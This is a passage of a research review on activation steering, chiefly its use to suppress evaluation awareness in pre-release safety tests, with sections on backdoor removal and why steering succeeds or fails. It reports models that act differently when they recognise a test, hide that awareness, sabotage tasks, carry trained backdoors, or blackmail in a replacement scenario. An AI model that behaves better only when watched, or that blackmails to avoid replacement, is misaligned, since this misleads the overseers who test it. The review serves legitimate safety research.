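An attention head normally concentrates on a few tokens. In prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 received 80% of the attention. Steering often moved attention from these tokens to the rest, and more so at higher strengths. In one maths problem, a model steered towards power-seeking generated a complaint that the prompt did not give the price of a pizza, although it did.

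Luo and colleagues first tried removing the main parts of r that affect attention, but this also removed most of the steering effect. Their method, SKOP, removes only the parts that most change the scores of important tokens relative to unimportant ones, and only in the 20% of heads where the problem is worst. They compared it with other methods on Llama 3.1 8B. In the table, a judge scored power-seeking from 1 to 4, and the other columns are percentages.

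| Method | Power-seeking | Truthfulness | Following instructions | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.83 | 46.1 | 26.2 | 75.2 |
| Difference of means | 2.49 | 76.8 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Conditional steering | 2.04 | 58.2 | 18.2 | 41.8 |
| Query steering | 2.55 | 66.1 | 11.5 | 22.5 |
| Query steering with SKOP | 2.51 | 65.9 | 25.0 | 66.6 |
| LoRA | 2.31 | 55.4 | 16.8 | 29.0 |

SKOP kept nearly all the effect of ordinary query steering and prevented most of the damage. Conditional steering had a weaker effect and still lost 33 points in maths. LoRA lost even more, so methods other than steering can also have severe side effects.

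The losses for difference of means are far larger than Ding and colleagues or Raj found. Luo and colleagues chose each strength for its effect on the target behaviour alone, so the comparison shows what happens when a developer steers as hard as possible. At a more moderate strength, SKOP would have less damage to prevent.

SKOP also helped with long prompts. In a test where the model had to find a fact in 16,000 tokens of text, the unsteered model succeeded 97.8% of the time. With a vector meant to make the model put its answer in quotation marks, accuracy fell to 72.6% under ordinary query steering and 88.2% with SKOP. The model also used the quotation marks more often with SKOP, in 71.6% of cases compared with 36.4% under ordinary query steering.

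Luo and colleagues ran the main comparison on two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and the long-prompt test on only one, with a single formatting instruction. They have not extended the method to the residual stream, where most steering takes place and an added vector changes keys, values and MLP outputs as well as queries. Their main experiments did not measure refusal, so a vector that doesn't harm a model's maths performance might still make the model less safe.

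## Can steering be trusted in safety testing?

Before developers release a model, they put it in situations where it could do harm and record what it does. The results are useful only if the model would act the same way in real use. But a model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave better than it otherwise would. Researchers often defend steering as a way to remove that awareness.

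*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* dates the first real signs of the problem to March 2024, when Claude 3 Opus remarked that a test of its ability to find a fact in a long text looked unrealistic. By September 2025, such recognition was complicating outside tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Open models can also distinguish tests from real use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that simple classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones using the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, and that the classifiers correctly identified current safety tests as tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues found that evaluation awareness followed a power law in model size across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters.

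It is less clear how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies on this. In one, models that mentioned being tested often behaved more safely. In the other, adding or deleting such remarks had at most a small effect on the answers.

A tester can tell the model that this is not a test, but a model that has learned to distrust such statements may ignore them. Steering is meant to act directly on the model's recognition that it is being tested. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* reports trouble steering Gemma towards false facts and raises the concern that larger models resist steering. It suggests that test awareness may be an easier target, because pushing against a hazy inference such as "this may be a test" might do less damage than pushing against a fact the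 model knows well.

### A model trained to act differently under test

Nobody knows how an ordinary model would behave if it did not suspect a test, so nobody can check whether steering has revealed that behaviour. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training a model to behave differently in tests and in deployment (real use), in a known and harmless way. The model would include type hints in its Python code during tests and omit them in deployment. Type hints are optional labels for the kind of data a variable holds.

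The training had two steps. The first continued the model's pretraining on documents that described this habit as a fact about the model. The documents also described the model as recognising that a connection with Wood Labs, a fictional company that evaluates models, always means a test. The second step was expert iteration, in which a model writes many answers and then trains on the ones that show the wanted behaviour, in this case using type hints in test settings. The finished model wrote type hints more often in tests than in deployment.

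The steering vector came from contrasting prompts that describe the two situations, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". One version averages the activation differences from 16 such contrasts. The activations came from the original model, before either training step, so the vector could not contain the link between tests and type hints that training created. This makes the experiment more realistic, because a real tester would usually lack examples of the hidden behaviour.

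When Hua and colleagues added the vector to the trained model, it wrote code as it did in deployment, even when the prompt contained the cue. The model had been trained to resist claims that it was deployed, so steering should have had an advantage over prompting. However, *Some short prompts can still trick an eval-aware model organism* reports that some short user prompts also made the model act as if deployed. Its author thinks the main steering result still holds but that the model is a slightly less useful benchmark for methods of suppressing evaluation awareness.

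The experiment gives good evidence that a vector from an earlier version of a model can switch off a habit that depends on recognising a test. But that habit, using type hints, is a minor stylistic one that the model learned in one narrow way. Good behaviour in a real safety test may depend on many things besides awareness of the test, such as the model's ordinary training to refuse harmful requests, and a vector could weaken those too.

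### A second test model and a better prompt

Donnelly and colleagues trained a similar test model from Qwen3.5-27B, but theirs could show test awareness on any subject. They fine-tuned it on documents about a fictional family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe someone is testing them. Further training taught the model to keep the sign in its answer but mention neither the sign nor the test in its written reasoning. The sign therefore shows when the model has recognised a test without saying so.

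They then tried to remove the sign with prompts and with several steering vectors. Of the vectors that did not harm performance, the most effective was the 16-contrast vector of Hua and colleagues, rebuilt from the original Qwen. They added it at six layers, scaled at each layer to 12% of the length of the residual stream. The table shows the percentage of answers with the sign. In every column, the system prompt also tells the model that it belongs to the fictional family.

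| Dataset | No intervention | Prompt: "deployment" | Prompt: "not an evaluation" | Steering towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7 | 98.3 | 0.1 | 90.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 99.9 | 97.9 | 0.5 | 79.1 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 63.2 | 61.0 | 0.9 | 37.9 |
| SG-Bench (jailbreaks) | 19.8 | 15.7 | 0.4 | 6.8 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

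On every dataset, steering worked better than telling the model it was deployed, but telling it that it was not being evaluated removed nearly every sign. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that the first prompt was weak because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. A comparison of steering with a single prompt could therefore favor either method, depending on the prompt's wording.

This model had not been trained to distrust its system prompt, so we can't infer from this result how a model with that training would behave. The result does show that the prompting baseline needs several versions even for this model. The model also rarely produced the sign of awareness on safety tests such as HarmBench, so steering had little awareness to remove. It responded mainly to questions that looked like exam questions, and hardly at all to cues that a request was meant to test its safety.

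### Anthropic's tests of Claude

*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic steered against evaluation awareness in the safety tests it ran before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. During post-training, the model had become more aware of being tested, and sparse autoencoder features related to evaluation, including one for AI safety, had become active more often. Anthropic's researchers steered with these features and with vectors made from contrasting prompts, such as ones telling the model that a scenario was fictional or real. This made the model mention being tested less often.

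*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a later Claude model's system card, the developer's report on its tests of the model. When steered with one of the vectors, the model misbehaved more often than unsteered Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but less often than unsteered Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other vectors, and random vectors used as controls, had much smaller effects.

The random vectors are good evidence that the strongest vector's effect depended on its direction and did not come simply from disrupting the model. But the intended vectors differed in how much they increased misbehaviour. If each had removed the model's awareness and done nothing else, the increases should have been about the same. So either the weaker vectors left much of the awareness in place, or the strongest one also increased misbehaviour in some other way.

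The comparison with older models is also hard to interpret, because only the new model was steered. The older models may have recognised the test and behaved better as a result. A fairer comparison would steer every model with a vector made in the same way.

### What a fall in spoken awareness can hide

Testers usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by having another language model look for remarks about tests in its reasoning. Steering can change this measure a great deal. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, steered three reasoning models, including QwQ, on requests from HarmBench. QwQ's measured rate of awareness was 22.9% without steering, 0% when they steered against awareness and 54.7% when they steered towards it. Steering against awareness also reduced the rate to zero in the other two models.

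The effect of steering on these remarks varies by model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering towards awareness raised a judge's score by up to about 0.7 in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, but by about 0.2 in the 32-billion-parameter version. Qwen3-32B gave empty responses at some combinations of layer and steering strength. Because an empty response neither mentions a test nor does harm, a careless count could record it as a success on both measures.

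A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Donnelly and colleagues cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models. When its researchers asked models after a test whether it had been one, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned tests unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

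*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a 2026 workshop paper, gives some evidence that a model's awareness of being tested can affect its behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it. In a model fine-tuned to act differently under test, the experimenters separated a direction for recognising the situation from one for choosing an action. Steering along a version of the recognition direction made the model act more as it did in tests, but it didn't mention tests correspondingly more often. When it did mention a test, this seemed to reinforce the change in behaviour.

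To find out whether steering has removed silent awareness, a tester has to read it from the activations, and current methods do this poorly. Donnelly and colleagues tested three kinds of method on their model, using the § sign as the right answer. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best simple classifier had a median score of 0.66 over four datasets. Activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, reached 0.63. According to a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Anthropic used an activation oracle to estimate silent awareness in a blackmail test and found very high rates in the unsteered model. If oracles are no more accurate on Claude than on Donnelly and colleagues' model, those estimates are rough.

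The 16-contrast vector steered best in this study but scored only 0.49 as a detector. The reverse can also happen. *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* examines whether a direction for evaluation awareness makes Llama 3.1 8B underperform on purpose. The direction distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts fairly well, scoring about 0.81 on the same kind of scale, but as the title indicates, it did not detect sabotage.

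A model's remarks about being tested are more closely linked to refusal when they concern a test of safety than when they concern a test of ability. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) had Qwen3-32B answer 55 harmful requests 500 times each. The model refused 34.7% of the time when it mentioned no test, 42.6% when it mentioned only a test of ability, such as following instructions, and 79.8% when it mentioned only a test of safety.

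They then steered against awareness with Hua and colleagues' vector. Among the remaining remarks, the share about ability alone fell from 28.9% to 18.7%, while the share about safety alone fell less, from 43.9% to 37.7%. The share of vague remarks rose from 18.5% to 41.9%. With only 55 requests, the change for safety could be chance. But a tester who reports that steering halved awareness might have removed mostly remarks that had little to do with refusal.

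Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted sentences of each kind into reasoning that had not mentioned a test. The largest difference in compliance they highlight was 21.9 percentage points, between a sentence about following complex instructions and one about the ability to refuse. The paper is inconsistent about which kind made the model more compliant, so this is better evidence that the wording affects compliance than of which wording increases it.

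### Steering with the wrong vector

The most direct challenge to this use of steering comes from Read and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, who repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, a large open-weight model. They used a well-known scenario in which an AI agent that is about to be replaced can blackmail someone. As a control, they built vectors in the same way from contrasts unrelated to testing, and these changed the rate of blackmail as much as the intended vectors did. Zhuang and Aranguri cite this result as a reason to doubt that awareness of being tested is a simple quantity that testers can lower at will.

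The control suggests that many sufficiently large changes to the activations may weaken the model's good behaviour in this scenario. This fits earlier findings that vectors for harmless concepts can weaken refusal. Without the control, a tester would have seen the model blackmail people more often when steered with a vector meant to reduce its awareness of being tested, and concluded that it had been behaving well only because it recognised the test.

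In Anthropic's test, the random vectors had much smaller effects than the strongest vector, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with the GLM-5 result. A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost at right angles to nearly every direction the model uses. An unrelated-concept vector is a difference between real activations, so it is more likely to overlap with those directions, which makes it a stricter control than a random vector.

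*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* describes a related problem in Kimi-K2.5, another large open-weight model. The experimenters tried nine contrasts, including four from Anthropic's system cards. Of those four, only the contrast between fiction and reality worked on Kimi, and it changed the model's harmfulness as well as its evaluation awareness. A new contrast, called a nudge, could raise or lower awareness and reduced harm at every strength.

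Steering with those two vectors leads to conflicting conclusions about whether the model behaves well only because it recognises a test. If it does, harm should rise when awareness falls, whichever vector lowers it, but harm did not rise when the nudge lowered awareness. The paper also reports that removing system prompt instructions for the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models, so a tester may sometimes be able to avoid the problem without steering.

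A vector about testing can change a model's conduct in unexpected ways. In a September 2026 experiment, researchers steered Qwen3.6-27B with a vector made from 270 pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair stated that a script would grade the answer and the other that a person would. Steering towards the script made the model more likely to let someone die or leak company secrets in role-play scenarios, and it lowered the model's TruthfulQA score. On 100 programming tasks, the model tried to look up the solution in the project's history 15 times when steered towards the script, 11 times without steering and 6 times when steered towards the human grader.

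Steering towards the script did not always make behaviour worse. It slightly reduced blackmail, and in a set of text adventure games it made the model less deceptive but more violent. The researchers suggest that training with automatic grading may have given the model a different character in that setting. A simpler possibility is that the vector makes a scenario seem more like a game with nothing at stake.

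One reader pointed out that the prompts differed in two ways, because the script checked whether an answer was correct while the person judged how good it was. The reader made separate vectors for the two differences and added a random vector of the same length. These were the rates of harmful behaviour in a smaller version of the experiment:

| Vector | Lethal action, strength −0.3 | Lethal action, strength 0.3 | Leaking, strength −0.3 | Leaking, strength 0.3 |
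|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 84% | 34% | 92% |
| Script or person only | 32% | 74% | 82% | 90% |
| Correctness or quality only | 22% | 92% | 38% | 92% |
| Random | 54% | 36% | 94% | 48% |

For lethal action, the original vector moved the rate by 70 percentage points between the two strengths and the random vector moved it by 18, so the vector's direction clearly seems to matter. For leaking, the random vector moved the rate almost as much as the original did (46 points compared with 58), though the opposite way. This was a quick check with a single random vector, and others might have had less effect. It still suggests that the lethal-action result is much more secure than the leaking result, a difference the original experiment could not have shown. The researchers agreed that they should add vectors for unrelated concepts.

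### Switching off backdoors

Testers would also like to use steering against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has trained into a model to appear only in response to a trigger. The trigger can be a style of writing, such as the exaggerated Gen Z slang that triggers one backdoor in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*. A tester who doesn't know the trigger can't provoke the behaviour, and *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports that some techniques can identify a tampered model but none reliably brings out the hidden behaviour.

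In November 2026, researchers tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by steering along a direction found by a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations). This worked no better than steering along random directions. Multiple-choice tests also missed damage that was visible in the models' written answers. If the researchers had relied on those tests and left out the random directions, they could have mistaken a drop in the hidden behaviour for a precise repair when the model was just working less well.

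### What a valid control must show

If a model behaves worse when steered, the vector may have removed its awareness of the test, made it more harmful directly, or weakened its safety training in general. The control has to separate these possibilities.

A safety test that uses steering should include several control vectors for unrelated concepts, made by the same method and added with the same length at the same layers and tokens. Suppose a model blackmails in 10% of runs without steering and in 40% with a vector meant to suppress its awareness of being tested. If ten control vectors give rates between 8% and 14%, the increase is specific to the awareness vector. If they give rates between 5% and 45%, the 40% result is not evidence about awareness. A single control vector can't distinguish these cases, because its rate may fall anywhere in the range.

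Even if a vector has a specific effect, it may be acting on something other than awareness. Zhuang and Aranguri note earlier work in which directions for suppressing awareness overlapped with directions for the user's intentions, so a vector might make the model comply because the user now seems harmless. Testers can check this by steering the model on requests where it shows no sign of suspecting a test, including unstated suspicion as far as they can measure it. Removing awareness should change little on these requests, so if misbehaviour rises as much as it does when the model suspects a test, the vector is probably causing it directly.

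If a steered model continues to behave well, the vector may have failed, so this result needs a different check. Testers can steer a model like the one Hua and colleagues trained, whose behaviour in deployment is known, and see whether the vector brings that behaviour out. This tests the method better than it tests any particular vector, because the vector would have to be rebuilt for the model under test.

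Finally, steering itself could reveal the test to the model. Fonseca Rivera and Africa argue that safety testers should not assume steering is invisible, because models can learn to detect it. Their fine-tuned models gradually turned many different added vectors towards one shared direction that signalled steering. A model with this ability might take any added vector as a sign of a test, including one meant to hide the test. Steering with vectors for unrelated concepts would not expose this problem by itself, because the model might detect those vectors just as easily. Testers also need to compare steered runs with unsteered ones and ask the model whether it noticed anything.

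## Why steering works for some behaviours and fails for others

If developers could predict which vectors will fail, they could discard them before testing. Researchers have investigated whether steering fails because of the examples used to make the vector, because the model doesn't represent the behaviour as a direction, or because of the unusual states that steering creates inside the model.

### Agreement among the examples

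A difference-of-means vector is the average of the differences between paired examples, even if those differences point in unrelated directions. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested whether vectors work better when the differences point in similar directions. They measured this by the cosine similarity between each difference and the steering vector, which is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Braun's thesis reports the same experiments at greater length.

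Suppose two pairs of examples give the differences (1, 0) and (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with it. If the second difference is (−0.8, 0.6) instead, the average is (0.1, 0.3) and both similarities fall to 0.32. The differences now partly cancel, so the average is less than half as long as before, although each difference still has length 1.

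Braun made steering vectors for 36 multiple-choice datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat, averaging the activation differences from 250 pairs for each vector and testing it on 500 other questions. In datasets where the differences had a higher average cosine similarity to the steering vector, steering had larger effects and shifted fewer inputs in the wrong direction. Both rank correlations were statistically significant. In the most steerable datasets, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector. In the least steerable ones, it was more than four times as long, because more of the differences cancelled out in the average. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, these ratios would correspond to average similarities of about 0.5 and less than 0.25.

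Braun blames most of the failures on inconsistent direction, rather than on some inputs needing a much bigger push than others. Relative to their average, the lengths of the differences varied about as much in steerable datasets as in unsteerable ones.

Cancellation makes this result harder to interpret, however. Braun added every vector at its natural length, so a behaviour with inconsistent examples got a weaker push as well as a less accurate one. Part of the correlation with effect size therefore comes from differences in vector length. The correlation with anti-steerable inputs is better evidence, because lengthening a vector should not usually reverse the direction of its effect.

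The second predictor is how well the vector's direction separates the positive activations from the negative ones. Braun projected every activation onto the line through the two averages and calculated

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

where m₊ and m₋ are the means of the two groups along the line and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. If the means are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4. With bell-shaped groups, only about 2% of the activations then fall on the wrong side of the midpoint. If the standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1 and about 31% do. A higher d′ also went with larger effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

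Braun repeated the analysis with directions found by two kinds of linear classifier, which separated the groups almost completely even in a dataset where steering worked badly. This doesn't show that a better direction was available, because Braun trained each classifier on 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each and measured separation on the same activations. With fewer points than dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random.

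### Seven ways to write the examples

If inconsistent examples cause the failures, better prompts might prevent them. Braun and colleagues compared seven prompt formats that combine up to three elements: an answer already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples.

All seven formats moved the average answer in the intended direction, but none was consistently best. Depending on the format, steering moved the answer the wrong way on 29% to 43% of test inputs. This range was 9.5% to 22.5% in the six most steerable datasets, and the share was around half in the six least steerable. Mostly the same datasets were easy to steer whichever format was used, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of formats. Results for individual questions were much less consistent across formats, and some of the correlations were negative.

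Vectors made from the same questions in different formats were often very different, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. In 2024, jacob g w had reported a more extreme case, in which several steering vectors at right angles to one another produced very similar behaviour. So even a behaviour that steers well may have more than one steering direction.

Braun concludes that steering is unreliable mainly because of how the model represents the behaviour, and that better training data probably can't fix this. But all seven formats used the same questions, so the experiment shows only that adding instructions and worked examples to a question doesn't help much. A different kind of example still might, as Wang and colleagues found with the texts that GPT-6 Astra invented for its edit of Qwen.

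Agreement between the differences can help predict which dataset will steer well in a given format, but it seems a poor way to choose the format. Adding instructions or worked examples made the differences agree much more. With an instruction and no filled-in answer, vectors from only ten pairs had a similarity above 0.95 with the vector from the full data for most datasets. Yet these vectors steered no more reliably. A likely reason is that every positive example contained the same instruction, so every difference included the effect of that instruction, whether or not it captured the behaviour.

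### Predicting steerability in newer models

Braun's experiments used one model from 2023. Bhattarai and Alhanai used six newer models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, to compare four possible predictors of steerability. They calculated the predictors on half of each dataset and measured steerability on the other half.

The best predictor was the ratio of separation to scatter, which they call the signal-to-noise ratio:

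‖μ‖² / (V₊ + V₋)

where μ is the steering vector, ‖μ‖ is its length, and V₊ and V₋ are the total variances of the positive and negative activations. The second was the average cosine similarity that Braun used. The third, manifold capacity, measures how easily a flat boundary can separate the two groups after the experimenter squeezes them into fewer dimensions. The fourth, intrinsic dimension, estimates how many independent ways the pair differences vary.

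| Predictor | Correlation with steerability in each model | Controlling for dataset | Controlling for layer | Correlation with recovery of the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Average similarity | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 | −0.42 |

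Some datasets and layers steer better than others, so a predictor could look good just by telling datasets or layers apart. The signal-to-noise ratio remained almost as predictive when Bhattarai and Alhanai removed the average effect of dataset or of layer. Intrinsic dimension lost almost all its predictive power when they controlled for layer, so it was probably tracking differences between layers.

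The last column comes from artificial data. In a real model nobody knows the true direction for a behaviour, so Bhattarai and Alhanai built activations of the form

x = αv₀ + β₁v₁ + β₂v₂ + …

Here v₀ is the true direction, and α tends to differ between positive and negative examples. The other directions are noise, and only a few are active in each example. A difference-of-means vector computed from these activations was closer to v₀ when the signal-to-noise ratio was higher (rank correlation 0.91). Its similarity to v₀ was only weakly related to the number of active noise directions (−0.33) and almost unrelated to how much the directions overlapped (−0.01).

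This supports the idea that some vectors fail because the examples give a poor estimate of the right direction. But the artificial data were built to contain a right direction, so they can't show that a real model has one. The correlations in real models may also partly reflect vector length, because a longer vector raises the ratio and, unless the experimenter rescales it, has a larger effect at the same steering strength. Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that they have not shown cause and effect, and that they tested only multiple-choice answers.

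The predictors are still useful because they take almost no extra work to calculate from activations the experimenter already has. A low ratio is a good reason to look for other examples before running any tests. A high ratio is less informative because it shows only that the examples differ consistently in some way. Tan and colleagues warned that the difference may be an accidental feature of the prompt, such as the answer letter, rather than the intended concept.

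### One vector for four tasks

The explanations based on agreement and separation attribute failure to a poorly estimated direction. In a note published in November 2026, Hewitt questions whether researchers should expect such directions at all. He considers two claims from the linear representation hypothesis, as researchers at Anthropic stated them in 2024. Under *intensity as scaling*, moving further along a concept's direction means more of that concept. Under *composition as addition*, the sum of two concepts' vectors represents both concepts together.

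Hewitt's first experiment used gradient descent to train a single vector and four steering strengths. At each strength, the vector steers the model towards a different one of four tasks and not towards the other three. One of the tasks is to write with negative sentiment.

Hewitt's vector produces one behaviour at one strength and replaces it with another at a different strength. This could not happen if scaling held, because a vector that makes the model's answers more negative at strength 1 would then make them more negative still at strength 2. Later layers must therefore process the same direction very differently depending on how far along it the activations lie.

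In Hewitt's second experiment, two trained vectors each steer well for their own task, but their sum steers for a third, unrelated task. Suppose one vector made the model gloomy and the other made it write in French. If their effects added, the sum would produce gloomy French. A result like Hewitt's would instead be a cheerful list in English.

One objection to vectors trained by gradient descent is that they are unnatural. Gradient descent may find a vector that meets the training objective by exploiting quirks the model would never use by itself. A difference-of-means vector instead comes from activations the model produced on real examples. Hewitt cites a 2026 post by Africa, which argues that such vectors should work partly because they are natural in this sense.

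Hewitt finds some merit in Africa's intuition but doesn't accept the distinction. Hewitt argues that an average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, and that nobody has shown it corresponds to a basic feature of the model. Hewitt adds that learned vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text, and challenges critics to define "natural" in a way that excludes these counterexamples.

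The point about performance is weaker than the others. On AxBench, vectors trained with Cao and colleagues' method did no better on average than the difference of means. Better steering also doesn't make a vector more natural, because an optimiser could steer well by exploiting quirks. But the missing definition is a serious problem for anyone who treats successful steering as evidence of how a model represents a concept. Hewitt's single vector steers successfully for four tasks, and it can't be *the* direction for all of them.

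Hewitt's result is less helpful for explaining why ordinary steering fails. It shows that some vectors have strange effects, but not that difference-of-means vectors do, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear. Experiments adding ordinary vectors together have had mixed results. Kocielnik and colleagues combined a direction for what a model says about risk with one for how it acts and usually got both effects, while Subbiah and colleagues found that combining two writing preferences weakened them considerably. Hewitt's result is a reason to expect surprises when changing the steering strength or combining vectors, but it doesn't predict which behaviours will be hard to steer or explain why the same ones tend to be hard in different models.

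### Curved paths through activation space

Models may represent some concepts along curves rather than straight lines. Earlier work found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A straight path between opposite points on that circle passes through the centre, which doesn't correspond to any day. A steering vector that moves activations in a straight line could similarly take them through regions that don't correspond to anything the model represents.

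In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this curvature. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress activations into short codes and rebuild them, and used these to estimate the distance between two activations along the surface on which the data lie. They then divided this by the straight-line distance between the two compressed codes. A ratio of 1 would indicate flat space, and the ratios were often well above 1 and differed between concepts. However, an autoencoder that shrinks distances when it compresses activations could give a high ratio even if the activations lay on a flat surface.

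One steering method uses a fixed transformation, polynomial kernel principal component analysis, to map activations into a space where the curve they follow is closer to straight. In that space, it moves each activation in the direction from the average of the negative examples to the average of the positive ones, then maps the result back. The mapping loses some information, so the method calculates what was lost from the original activation and adds it back at the end. Equal steps in the transformed space can become steps of different sizes and directions in the original space, so the change can differ from one activation to another.

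On artificial data shaped like patches of a sphere, the curved method did about as well as linear steering when curvature was low and much better when it was high. But the spheres with high curvature were also smaller, so a linear step of the same size would overshoot them by more. The results in two small language models were less consistent. The table shows how far each method moved the behaviour.

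| Behaviour | Phi-3.5 mini, linear | Phi-3.5 mini, curved | Llama 3.2 1B, linear | Llama 3.2 1B, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Multiple choice, percentage points* | | | | |
| Corrigibility | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| *Free text, judge's score out of 100* | | | | |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
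| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

The curved method won seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons but only three of the eight free-text ones. If curvature were the main reason for failure, the curved method should help most where linear steering is weakest. The corrigibility result in Phi fits this, but linear steering moved every multiple-choice behaviour in Phi by less than 3 points while working very well on the same model's free text. A poor choice of layer or range of strengths for the linear vectors on the multiple-choice questions could also explain this pattern.

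Llama's corrigibility examples provide more persuasive evidence. Raval and colleagues sorted the negative activations into clusters and computed a separate difference-of-means vector for each. These vectors pointed in substantially different directions from one another and from the overall vector. A single vector is therefore a compromise that suits some inputs better than others, which would help explain anti-steerable inputs and why the pair differences in some datasets point in different directions. But corrigibility was also the only multiple-choice behaviour on which the curved method did worse in Llama, so adapting the direction to each input wasn't enough to strengthen steering.

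*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) gives a different kind of support for curved paths. It compares three paths between two activations: a straight line, a path that stays close to activations the model naturally produces, and a path chosen to keep the model's outputs close to natural ones. The second and third paths are approximately the same, which suggests that the curvature is related to behaviour.

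### States that no prompt produces

Steering may fail because it puts the model in a state that it never reaches in ordinary use. Mishra and colleagues proved that steering almost always does this in models with smooth components. A steered activation on one prompt equals a natural activation on another only if the distance between them is zero. This distance is a smooth function of the weights, of a kind that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a vanishingly small set of weights. They show that it isn't zero everywhere, so the probability of a match is zero.

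The proof also covers difference-of-means vectors, even though these come from the model's own activations. If an experimenter chooses a vector that makes the steered activation match a natural one at one token, the two almost surely differ again at the next.

Mishra and colleagues illustrated the result in three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, using an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. The algorithm recovered the original prompts from natural activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token. When they instead chose the token at each position whose activation was closest to the steered one, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model responded to that prompt as if unsteered.

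They also tried to imitate the Llama model's steered state with up to 64 worked examples in the prompt. With enough examples, the model's refusals fell much as they did under steering, but its activations moved *further* from the steered ones. Prompting and steering seem to have produced similar behaviour through different internal mechanisms.

The proof that no prompt can exactly match steered activations can't explain why some vectors fail, because it applies equally to vectors that succeed. It applies even to a vector far too weak to change a single word of the output. A more plausible cause of failure is how far the steered activations are from natural ones, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work. Raj's experiments suggest that this distance matters for side effects, since vectors that were longer relative to the residual stream did more damage to the model's predictions of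 ordinary text.

### Failures that a better direction would not fix

Some failures, such as those with rhyme and with instructions that contain a varying detail, probably happen because steering adds the same vector at every token. Cleaner examples or a curved path would not supply the missing detail.

A vector can also accurately capture the wrong thing. Kocielnik and colleagues made vectors from descriptions of a risk-taker, and these changed what the model said about itself but not how it played. Experimenters can discover such a failure only by testing the behaviour itself.

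Differences between model families remain mostly unexplained. The signal-to-noise ratio can show that a dataset separates more cleanly in one model than in another, but it can't show which parts of the models' design or training caused the difference. The largest set of failures across families also involved function vectors and task vectors, and neither Braun nor Bhattarai and Alhanai tested their predictors on those.

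## Why failed steering experiments go unreported, and what publishing them changes

No study appears to have counted the failed steering experiments that went unreported, so nobody knows how much the published record overstates the success of steering. The evidence of overstatement comes from other sciences, other areas of machine learning, and a few steering projects whose researchers reported what went wrong.

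### The file drawer problem

*The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results* (Rosenthal, 1979) gave the problem its usual name. Psychologists generally call a result significant if chance alone would produce it no more than 5% of the time. So if 100 teams look for effects that don't exist, about five will seem to find one. In Rosenthal's extreme case, journals print those five studies and the other 95 stay in file drawers, so every published finding is wrong even if all 100 teams worked honestly.

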